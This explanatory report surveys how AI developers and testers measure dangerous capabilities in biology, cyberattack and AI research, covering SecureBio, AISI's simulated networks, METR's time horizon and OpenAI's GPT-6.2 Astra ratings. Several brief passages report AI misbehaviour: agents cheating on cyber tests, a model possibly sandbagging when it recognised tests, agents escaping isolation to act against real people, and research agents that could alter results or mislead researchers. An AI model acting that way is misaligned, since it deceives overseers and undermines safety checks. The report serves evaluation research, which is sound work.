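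Google DeepMind's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes tests that used multiple-choice questions from other organisations and open-ended questions from specialists. The multiple-choice questions came from SecureBio (on virology), three parts of LAB-Bench (a collection of biology research questions from the non-profit FutureHouse), and the biology and chemistry sections of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. The specialists tested whether the models could help with the stages at which an attacker would be likely to fail. They found increasingly detailed technical knowledge, but no Gemini model at the time consistently or completely got a user through those stages. In August 2025 Google DeepMind judged that a later version, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, might have enough technical knowledge to have reached the company's alert threshold for these weapons.

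### What testers found in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. OpenAI rated the model High, but not Critical, for biological and chemical capabilities. According to thezvi, who reviewed the card, the model did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests for High and slightly better overall on its tests for Critical.

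That is surprising, given that OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claimed that the model was the best in the world for scientists and had gained 9 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of scientific work done at a computer terminal. Outside testers also disagreed with one another.

SecureBio had access to the model from 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November. It tested several versions with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. It also did modestly better on questions about human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and on World-Class Biology, a test of highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio concluded that the changes were mixed and did not amount to a distinct jump in ability.

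A gain of three points is small on a test like this. The four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested scored from about 59% to 62%, though they differed only in their safeguards. Infobae also reported that GPT-6 Astra's result on World-Class Biology was corrected from 61.6% to 59.2%, because the model had used web search and the models it was compared with had not. Small differences in the set-up can evidently change a score by about as much as a new model does.

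SecureBio's other tests required the model to act as an agent. The version without safeguards did well at rebuilding published biological AI tools from scientific papers, and some of the rebuilt tools outperformed the originals. The same version scored 69.8% on a test of evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. The equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher, at 72.8%.

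The finding SecureBio considered most consequential was that an early version of the model, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of the requests in the DNA-screening test. Earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. A test of ability alone would have missed the low refusal rate, since the model's ability had hardly changed.

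Sequitur Research, another outside group, studied how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could complete without help. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card's account of the method. In a simulated, well-equipped laboratory, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of the results. It planned the experiments, operated the instruments, handled samples and recovered from mistakes, and nobody steered it once a run had begun. The work would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. thezvi described the result as a large improvement. OpenAI has not yet decided what score on this test would be concerning.

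OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get sensitive, unpublished information about biological threats out of a version of the model without safeguards. The experts used short, open-ended prompts, imitating someone with no specialist knowledge looking for a dangerous idea. OpenAI withheld the details. The experts concluded overall, in a verdict Turner reproduced, that the model "shows weakness" and struggled to combine known concepts into new threats.

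These results can be reconciled, because a model's scores on exam questions can stay flat while it gets much better at completing long, multistep work, which was largely what OpenAI's launch claims were about. thezvi favoured another explanation, that the model had recognised the tests and held back, but he presented this as his best fit to the data, not as something the card established. The simpler explanation accounts for most of the pattern, although it doesn't rule his out.

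Sequitur's result is probably the most worrying for the Critical threshold. Its test used harmless organisms but came close to one of the two routes to that level, making a biological threat without human intervention. The two experts' verdict is reassuring about novices looking for ideas, but less so about the other route, helping an expert, because an expert would not ask a novice's questions. OpenAI seems to take the possibility of reaching Critical seriously. In a passage that thezvi quoted, it wrote that it was beginning to prepare for crossing the threshold in biology and was working out four scenarios in detail.

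### Knowing a procedure and carrying it out

The question sets test knowledge, but making a weapon also takes materials, equipment, money and practical skill. The Virology Capabilities Test partly addresses this limitation, because its questions draw on laboratory experience and include images. But each question already contains an expert's accurate description of what mattered in a failed experiment. A novice asking a model for help might leave out the detail that explains the failure, or not realise that anything had failed.

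There is some evidence of a wide gap between how well models score on exams and how well they answer beginners' questions. In a 2025 laboratory trial with novices, the models often gave wrong advice, according to a SecureBio and RAND analysis of the transcripts summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Recent stories*. The analysts inferred that the novices' lack of hands-on know-how was not the only obstacle.

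Defenders of these tests can reply that a low score is still informative, as it was on Kinniment and colleagues' 12 tasks. If a model can't answer questions about a stage where an attacker needs advice, it is unlikely to get the attacker through that stage.

I think that reply is right, within limits.

The inference from a low score to low risk holds only if the questions cover the stage where the attacker needs help, and if the testers have dealt with refusals and drawn out what the model knows. It also fails if the attacker already has the knowledge the model lacks and wants help with something else. For example, a trained biologist might use a model that is poor at virology questions but good at operating a laboratory.

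### Once models outscore the experts

The larger difficulty is that frontier models no longer get low scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, nearly three times the expert baseline, so nobody can use that test to argue that it lacks the knowledge. A high score is weaker evidence than a low one, because it does not show whether anyone could build a weapon with the model's help.

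The model still gets well over a third of the questions wrong, so its score can rise further. But gains are harder to interpret once a model has passed the expert baseline. A rise from 15% to 25% would have taken a model past the typical virologist, whereas a rise from 61% to 71% might reflect more help for an attacker or better performance on obscure questions that no attacker would need to ask.

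The answer key becomes less reliable as models improve. When a model disagrees with the key, evaluators usually assume the model is wrong. That assumption is weaker once the model regularly outscores the kind of people who wrote the key, and checking a disputed answer may require an experiment.

OpenAI is trying a test that avoids this problem, called Bio-Probe, which Turner also described. It uses 21 unpublished experimental results that OpenAI collected from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the result supports the hypothesis. The answer comes from the experiment, and the model cannot have read it in a journal. However, 21 results are too few to distinguish between models of similar ability, and OpenAI describes the test as exploratory. In another exploratory test, EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new methods for prediction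 tasks in computational biology, and OpenAI scores the methods separately for accuracy and novelty.

SecureBio has moved in a similar direction. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) wrote in *SecureBio AI* that a central aim of its work in 2025 was to move beyond testing whether a model knows biology and assess whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. The newer tests come closer to measuring this, but they don't yet have a score, fixed in advance, at which a developer would have to act. Such scores made the older tests useful for decisions.

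## Hacking tasks carried out by AI agents in simulated networks

Hacking happens on computers, so a model with the right tools can do the whole job itself. Testers build a target, tell an agent to break into it, and check whether it succeeds. Biology tests that go beyond written questions are harder to set up because they need a laboratory, or at least a convincing simulation of one.

### The parts of an agent test

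Testers begin with one or more virtual computers (computers simulated in software) that have no connection to real systems. This isolation sometimes fails. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed in 2026 that agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests.

The agent gets a goal, usually to find a "flag", a secret string of text that it can reach only by breaking in. It also gets a computer with standard security tools. A scaffold runs the model's commands, as in Kinniment and colleagues' tests.

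Testers limit how long an agent can work on a task. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a set of hacking puzzles from Stanford University, stopped each agent after 15 rounds. AISI instead limits tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on AISI's simulated networks. Anthropic's model was still improving when it reached that limit, so a failure means only that the agent did not succeed within its token limit.

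A program checks whether the agent has found the right flag, which is a string of text. This is more reliable than grading an open-ended answer about biology, because the string either matches or doesn't. But a match doesn't show how the agent got the flag, so somebody still has to read the record of what the agent did. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

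Many tests also give a partial score. Zhang and colleagues split each puzzle into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw, and counted how many the agent answered correctly. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10% of the puzzles unaided but answered 46.8% of the smaller questions correctly, the highest share of the eight models. Because the smaller questions also give hints, the 46.8% partly measures how well the model follows guidance.

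### Puzzles, real software and whole networks

These tests differ mostly in how closely their targets resemble those a real attacker would face. Zhang and colleagues took their puzzles from four hacking competitions. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, uses flaws that programmers had already found and fixed in real software. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones.

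| Test | What the agent has to do | Size | Time for humans | Best early result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find the hidden answer to a competition puzzle | 40 puzzles | 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes | 17.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| CyberGym | Write an input that triggers a known flaw | 1,507 flaws in 188 projects | About 5 hours per flaw | 22.0% (GPT-5, with its reasoning mode on) |
| The Last Ones | Work through a company network to a protected database | 1 network, 32 steps | About 20 hours | 3 of 10 runs (Claude Mythos Preview) |

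The human times are not directly comparable. Cybench uses the actual time taken by the first team to solve each puzzle, so a typical specialist would take longer. CyberGym's five hours come from an earlier study of experts who reproduced flaws from public reports, and AISI's 20 hours is an estimate.

The time people took to solve a Cybench puzzle predicted very well whether agents would solve it. No agent working unaided solved a puzzle that had taken people more than 11 minutes, while at least one agent solved 73% of the puzzles that had taken 11 minutes or less. The choice of scaffold had less consistent effects. Given three attempts and a fuller set of terminal controls, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 17.5% to 20.0% and GPT-4o fell from 17.5% to 10.0%. There were only 40 puzzles, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one more and GPT-4o solved three fewer.

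AISI's own puzzles give a better picture of progress since then. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. About a year later, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* described this gap as within the margin of error. By then, every frontier model had fully solved the basic tasks, so those no longer distinguished between models. AISI estimates that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete has been doubling every few months.

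CyberGym is closer to real security work because the agent has to search through software that people use, sometimes millions of lines long. The agent gets a description of a flaw and the code from before the repair, then writes an input meant to crash the program. It succeeds if an automatic check finds that the input crashes the old version but not the repaired one. Wang and colleagues also made easier and harder variants, ranging from one that includes the repair to one with no description of the flaw. Reasoning before acting greatly improved GPT-5's score, which was 7.7% without it.

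The agents also found 34 previously unknown flaws, which the researchers reported to the software's maintainers. Few benchmarks have such direct evidence that the skill they measure is useful outside the benchmark.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) argues that a crash that occurs only in the old version does not prove that the agent triggered the flaw in the description, because the same repair may also have removed a different flaw that caused the crash. This is a serious weakness in the automatic check if the aim is to measure how well an agent reproduces bug reports. It matters less for judging danger, since an agent that finds a different real flaw has also shown a worrying skill.

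A larger limitation is that CyberGym does not require the model to turn a flaw that causes a crash into a working exploit, as an attacker would have to. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on this skill with another benchmark, ExploitBench, and the model scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen those flaws during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws during the test, so exposure in training cannot explain all of its ability.

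In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside testing company Irregular reports testing the model on challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the hard ones, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top tier, which Irregular calls Elite.

Most of this work treats the model as an attacker, though defenders need the same skills. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) covers both sides with 920 tasks in which an agent must find a flaw, trigger it and then fix it. The median project has about 613,000 lines of code.

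### Which parts of an attack become cheaper

A model can do very well on hacking puzzles without helping criminals much, if the puzzles cover work that criminals already find easy. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a way to find the work where AI would make more difference. They argued that the main risk from AI is that work which used to need a lot of time, money or expertise will need far less.

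The gang attacking the electricity company might need 100 hours of skilled work: 70 to find a way in, 25 to move through the network and 5 to write convincing emails. A model that writes the emails perfectly would save the gang 5 hours, while one that only halves the time needed to find a way in would save 35. Testers who looked only at how well each model did its own task would rank the first model higher, even though the second helps the gang more.

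The framework has four steps:

1. Collect a "basket" of typical attacks, like the basket of goods that economists use to track inflation.
2. Split each attack into stages, from studying the target to stealing data or doing damage, and find the stages that cost people most.
3. Build or choose tests for those expensive stages.
4. Run the tests and estimate how much the model would reduce the cost of each attack.

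Rodriguez and colleagues chose a basket of seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks that use unknown flaws, after analysing more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and Google's records of other incidents. They identified the expensive stages by combining data from past break-ins with a survey in which experts estimated the relative cost of each stage in historical cases.

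An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash attempted 50 unpublished challenges from the company Pattern Labs, with a limit of 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. It often made small errors in its commands, which were especially damaging in long tasks, or fell back on generic strategies and kept trying minor variations of them.

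More surprisingly, the model succeeded on 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection and 30% of those about writing malware, but only about 11% of those about gathering information and 6% of those about exploiting flaws. The authors suggested that avoiding detection required fewer long sequences of perfectly typed commands. They concluded that existing evaluations focused too much on exploitation and overlooked stages of an attack where AI showed more potential. The 50 challenges were spread over several skills, so each percentage depends on only a few tasks and the ranking is suggestive at best.

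Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities and that AI at the time mainly increased the speed and scale of attacks. Newer models have long since overtaken the one they tested. Their method has aged better, though it is still unfinished. They wanted to score how much each attack would cost with and without AI, but their main results are success rates and a chart of *potential* savings. To measure actual savings, they would have needed to time people doing the same stages with and without a model.

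Testing the stages of an attack separately also doesn't show whether an agent can connect them. An agent that can complete every stage when it starts each one fresh might still lose track of earlier findings halfway through a full attack.

### AISI's 32-step network

In The Last Ones, a simulated hacking task, the agent starts with access to a network of around 20 machines in four sections, but without any login details. It must reach a protected internal database and take the data. The task's 32 steps form nine milestones, which allow testers to give partial credit (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

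In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Most of that lead came from the three finished runs. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's average.

Small improvements on each step can also sharply raise the completion rate on a long task. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and success on one did not affect the next. A model that got through each step 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its runs, while one that did so 98.4% of the time would finish 60%. Real steps are not equally hard, but the calculation shows why Shevlane and colleagues wanted scores that change well before a model becomes dangerous. The average number of steps completed would have given some warning, while the completion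 rate stayed at zero until Mythos Preview.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. In AISI's first results for GPT-5.5, the model finished 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

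AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The April version of Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack, but AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The newer checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

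### What ten runs can establish

Ten runs per checkpoint are too few to reliably tell a checkpoint that succeeds six times from one that succeeds three times. The usual 95% interval, a range of success rates reasonably compatible with the result, is about 11% to 60% for 3 of 10 and about 31% to 83% for 6 of 10, so the two overlap a great deal. If both checkpoints had the same success rate of about 45%, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

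The results from The Last Ones do not clearly show that the newer checkpoint was better. AISI had other reasons to think it was, including its success on Cooling Tower. It is also hard to rank GPT-5.5 against either checkpoint on these results alone.

However, an attacker may not need a high success rate, because they can often repeat a failed run. If each run has a 30% chance of success, the chance that ten independent runs all fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the chance of at least one success is about 97%. The table shows the same calculation for both ends of the interval around 3 of 10.

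| Chance of success in one run | At least one success in 3 runs | At least one success in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 30% | 69% |
| 30% | 66% | 97% |
| 60% | 94% | More than 99.9% |

Which success rate matters more depends on the attacker. The 97% rate over repeated attempts applies to a spy who wants one company's research and can keep trying unnoticed, while a saboteur who has to black out a region on a particular day, or who will lose access as soon as anyone notices the first attempt, has only a 30% chance of success.

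At a 30% success rate per run, a ransom gang that attacked a thousand companies once each could expect about 300 break-ins if every company was as weak as AISI's simulated one. The gang would care about the cost of each success rather than which companies it broke into, and each success would cost, on average, a little over three times as much as a run.

It is doubtful that repeated attempts are independent. All of AISI's runs attacked the same network from the same starting point, so the 30% success rate reflects luck and variation in the model's choices on that one network. On a different network, a single obstacle might stop the model every time. If the model could always break into three networks in ten and never into the other seven, its average success rate would still be 30%, but ten attempts on one randomly chosen network would also give it only a 30% chance of breaking in. Attempts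 are even less independent if the defender learns from each failed attack.

The figure for repeated attempts seems a better guide than the average to whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because the threshold concerns what the model can do and testers rarely know how often an attacker will be able to retry. Reporting only the average would make an unreliable but capable model look safer than it is.

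### A harder network falls

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest network so far. AISI spent five months building the network, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately build in a way through. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

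GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulated network in all 12 runs. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it finished, and that an unrelated fault cut one more run short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. For 12 successes out of 12, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 76% to 100%, so it hardly matters on this network whether a model gets one attempt or many.

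The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Rodriguez and colleagues' framework requires figures like these, but calculating a saving also requires knowing what a human team would charge for the same job. AISI also observed the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them and repairing their own tools, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash had mostly repeated itself when it got stuck.

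Some features of the test made it easier than AISI intended. A setup error gave the agents access to internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks. OpenAI's safeguards were switched off, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

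Twelve successes against one network are also weak evidence of how many others a model could compromise. On Irregular's set of multi-stage attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol but well below the 100% success rate on Zero Energy.

### The missing defenders

The most serious objection to all these results is that nobody was defending the networks. A real company might have staff who notice an intruder, disconnect the affected machines and change the passwords. This weakness was known well before these tests. In a February talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said that hacking puzzles, among other faults, represent defensive monitoring poorly, and described AISI's plans for more realistic networks with defensive tools.

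AISI largely accepts the objection. In April it acknowledged that its networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that agents faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. It said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It also expected undefended networks to become too easy to tell the best models apart, and promised networks with monitoring and real-time response.

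The machines in Zero Energy ran endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity and tries to block it, but no person or AI system responded to attacks. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the results did not show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

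A median run of more than 15 hours would give such a team plenty of time to notice something. But an agent that isn't penalised for setting off alarms has little reason to be careful, so its behaviour in these tests is poor evidence of how many it would set off if stealth mattered. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) quotes AISI calling its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' technical skill, since a human operator or a better scaffold could improve on it, but the success rate against a defended company could still be lower.

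The objection matters more for some targets than for others. Many organisations have nobody watching their networks at night, so a test without defenders is realistic for them. Haigh noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real companies' systems. The objection matters much more for the electricity company, which has staff watching for intruders. OpenAI separates its two cyber thresholds in roughly the same way, between reasonably well-defended targets and hardened ones. It had already rated Astra Critical in September, before AISI published these results.

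A network in which an alarm could end the attempt would test the disputed point directly. Mathur described two changes for the next version of Zero Energy: stronger isolation between parts of the network, and separate tests for agents that start outside and inside it. These changes would fix the setup error but would not add defenders.

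## Tests of whether AI can do AI research

OpenAI and Google track skill at AI research because it affects how soon every other dangerous ability arrives. An agent that makes language models train faster harms nobody directly, whereas one that breaks into a network may do harm at once. Suppose a developer gets 12 months' warning before its models become dangerously good at biology, and needs six months to prepare safeguards. If AI research sped up fivefold, the warning would shrink to less than two and a half months, but the safeguards might still take six unless AI sped up that work too.

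OpenAI gives much the same reason in its framework, warning that new risks could emerge faster than its oversight practices can identify them. Google also warns of theft, because someone with enough computing power who stole a model that could fully automate AI research might soon have abilities far beyond Google's other thresholds. Google recommends much tighter security for such a model than for one at its weapons or cyber CCL, though it says the whole industry would have to adopt the same measures.

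A research agent could also do damage while it works. In passages of the GPT-6.2 card that thezvi quoted, OpenAI describes an agent that alters test results, generates unsuitable training data or misleads researchers about an experiment. Each of these actions might look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm, but could compromise the safety measures on later models. Research agents may also have opportunities to obtain passwords or model weights.

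### Competitions and replications

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) built *MLE-bench* from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from data. An agent receives a competition's description, the training data and a tool that checks only whether its submission has the right format. It has 24 hours and one graphics processor to train a model and produce a file of predictions, for example about how quickly different strands of vaccine RNA will degrade.

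A program scores the agent's file against answers the agent has not seen, then works out where that score would have placed on the competition's leaderboard. The main measure is the share of competitions in which the agent would have won at least a bronze medal, which in a large competition means finishing in roughly the top 10%. OpenAI's o1-preview reached bronze level or better in 16.9% of competitions, and in 34.1% when it had eight attempts at each.

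The human comparison is unusually broad, since thousands of people entered some of these competitions, but it is also inexact. Competitors often had weeks or months, and those in the older competitions lacked techniques that are now in any model's training data. Kaggle also keeps many of its answers private, so Chan and colleagues often had to set aside part of the public training data as a new test. A "medal" is therefore an estimate of how the agent would have done in the original competition.

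Kaggle competitors know exactly what to predict and how Kaggle will score it, while researchers usually have to work out more for themselves. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, gets somewhat closer to research by asking an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications, and can search the web but may not use the original authors' code. It has to write all the code itself, including a script that reruns the experiments, and the testers run that script on a fresh machine.

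Starace and colleagues wrote the grading rubric with the papers' own authors. It breaks the 20 replications into 8,316 small requirements, which cover whether the code is right, whether it ran and whether its results match the paper's. Each requirement has a weight. If the main method counts for two-thirds of a paper and a follow-up experiment for one-third, an agent that meets 60% of the requirements for the method and none for the follow-up scores 40%. A language model grades the attempts, because experts would need many hours for each one.

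Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the original study, with an average score of 21.0%. People who had or were studying for PhDs in machine learning attempted some of the same papers. On three of them, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, while o1 scored 26.6%. o1 was ahead in the early hours because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but then it made little further progress and the people overtook it. The size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison covers only three papers, but the pattern suggests that o1 was weak at noticing and fixing what had gone wrong.

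Scores on *MLE-bench* rose fairly quickly. R&D-Agent, a system from Microsoft researchers that combined two OpenAI models, won medals in about 30% of competitions in 2025. Progress on *PaperBench* is harder to track because OpenAI later reported results on only ten of the papers. OpenAI used both benchmarks in its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2, alongside a test based on its own staff's code changes and a set of questions called OPQA. Of those four tests, only *MLE-bench*, in a revised form, is among the five that OpenAI used for its November 2026 rating of GPT-6.2 Astra. Replacing tests keeps the evaluations difficult, but outsiders can't track most of the scores across that year.

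### METR's time horizon

METR, which began as ARC Evals, measures a model's "time horizon", which does not depend on any single benchmark. Kwa, West and colleagues describe it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They paid skilled people to do a large collection of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and recorded how long each took. They then had AI agents attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the human time rises. A model's time horizon is the human time at which its curve gives a 50% chance of success.

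The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two changes the exponent by the same amount as going from ten to twenty.

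For a model with a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.8, the formula gives an 83% chance of success on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 17% on a 16-hour task. Someone who needed the model to succeed four times in five could rely on it only for tasks of up to about an hour and 12 minutes.

The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the model takes or how long anyone could leave it unsupervised. It also depends on which people METR times. In one comparison, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the staff who maintained it. A task rated at eight hours might therefore take an experienced team member about an hour.

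In 2025 the best model had a time horizon of around an hour, and this had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The method becomes less reliable as models improve.

METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It has too few tasks that long, so the horizon of a strong model depends on extending the curve beyond most of the data. If METR had 20 tasks of eight hours each and β were again 0.8, a model that solved 16 of them would have a horizon of about 27 hours. Solving three more would raise the horizon to about 103 hours, almost four times as long.

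The result also depends on how testers score runs in which a model passes by exploiting a fault in the test. They can count such a run as a failure, leave it out or count it as a success. If a model solved ten of the 20 tasks honestly, cheated on six and failed four, those choices would give horizons of 8 hours, about 18 hours and about 27 hours. Counting cheating as failure helps avoid overstating a model's skill, but it may understate the danger, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly.

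### The tests behind the High rating

OpenAI found that none of its three GPT-5.6 models reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement. In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High, the first such model it had released outside the company. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach the threshold. The card describes five tests, which OpenAI divides into an initial and a secondary stage.

| Test | Stage | What the model has to do | How OpenAI judges it |
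|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Read the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments | Whether it finds the cause of the failure |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a kernel, a small program for one calculation, to run on an OpenAI chip | Whether it gives the same output as a reference version, faster |
| NanoGPT | Secondary | Speed up the training of a small language model from scratch | Time needed to reach a set level of accuracy |
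| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Improve an already trained model at a particular task, on a fixed budget of time and computing power | Improvement on the task |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Train and refine a model on competition data | Rank against reference solutions |

All five tests cover work that a research engineer does. Internal Research Debugging seems the most realistic, because the failures came from OpenAI's own work and the model is unlikely to have read about them. The most striking result was on NanoGPT, which thezvi called a huge jump. He took it as a sign of how quickly a model can go from little help to very helpful once it is good enough. He also wanted OpenAI to look harder at why some scores had fallen.

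A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is like that of giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. None of the five tests measures this effect directly, because none includes a researcher. To do that, OpenAI would have to compare similar projects with and without the model.

The difference could be large. In a ten-week project, a researcher might spend four weeks writing and fixing code and six weeks choosing experiments, waiting for training runs and interpreting the results. A model that halved the coding time would cut the project to eight weeks, and one that did all the coding instantly would cut it to six. The second model would do far better on a test like KernelGen 1P, but the project would go only a third faster than with the first, because the test leaves out most of the remaining work.

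The tests may also understate a model's effect on research, because a model that fails at long, independent tasks such as NanoGPT could still save every researcher hours a day by answering questions and checking code. So they are reasonable evidence that a model has an engineer's skills, but weak evidence of how much it speeds up OpenAI's research. thezvi thought the tests did not give a great picture on their own but were good enough when combined with a general sense of the model from using it inside the company.

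The gap between Astra and Sol also depends on the measure. thezvi noted that the two models score very close together on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, but differ substantially on several other tests. If OpenAI had set its threshold by general ability, it would have had trouble explaining why one model was above it and the other below.

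OpenAI's framework requires less for this rating than for High in biology or cyber. It requires strong security controls but no particular safeguards before release. OpenAI describes the level as a milestone by which it should have made significant progress on the large investments in safety research and security that it will need at Critical. For Astra, OpenAI went beyond these requirements by expanding its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and tightening the containment of models during internal training and testing.

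### A developer's own record as evidence

Google partly deals with the problem of the missing researchers by counting its own rate of progress as evidence, alongside test results.

Google uses its own researchers' experience with a model to judge whether it can do AI research, but not to judge its potential for misuse, because its staff are not trying to build weapons or black out cities. Its testers can spend a few weeks drawing out a model's abilities, but a hostile state might spend years on it, so a poor test result could be misleading. For AI research, Google's staff want the model to speed up their work, have enormous computing power, and use the model every day on real problems. If they have tried hard and got little help from it, an outsider probably won't get much more.

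That is plausible for a terrorist group or a small company, but less so for OpenAI or Anthropic, which could organise the work better than Google even if they worked no harder. Google expects any acceleration to come more from systems of models built into its researchers' workflows than from a model alone. A rival that had rebuilt its workflows around AI agents could therefore get much more from a similar model, and Google's record would not show this.

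Records of a company's research progress are also hard to interpret. A company that buys more chips and hires more people will speed up even if its models contribute nothing, and there is no otherwise identical company without AI to compare it with. Interpretation is even harder for outsiders, who can rerun a published benchmark but can't inspect a company's research history.

The greatest drawback of such a record is that it arrives late. OpenAI accepts one showing progress at five times the 2024 pace as one of its two indicators of the Critical level, and calls it a lagging indicator. In its example, a new generation of models would take about four weeks. If confirmation took four months, the company would by then have built about four generations, each presumably more dangerous than the last. The other indicator, an agent that is superhuman as a research scientist, could give an earlier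 warning if there were a good test for it.

### Research without an answer key

One possible test would give agents questions from unpublished research. The agents could not have learned the answers in training, and they would have no rubric or leaderboard to aim at. The original researchers would judge the results.

An agent could do all the engineering in such a test and still reach conclusions that the original researchers reject. That agent would have much of what OpenAI's High level describes, but it would not yet be a superhuman scientist. Good scores on the five tests in the GPT-6.2 card could not rule out this kind of failure, because in each test someone other than the agent has already decided what counts as a good result.

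The judges would know the questions better than anyone, so they would be good at spotting weak reasoning, but they might undervalue approaches that differ from the ones they had already settled on. Blind judging, in which experts assess human and AI answers without knowing which is which, would help. The process would still be slow and expensive, because each new case needs a question that nobody has published on and specialists willing to spend days on the answers.

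## Trials that measure a model's effect on people

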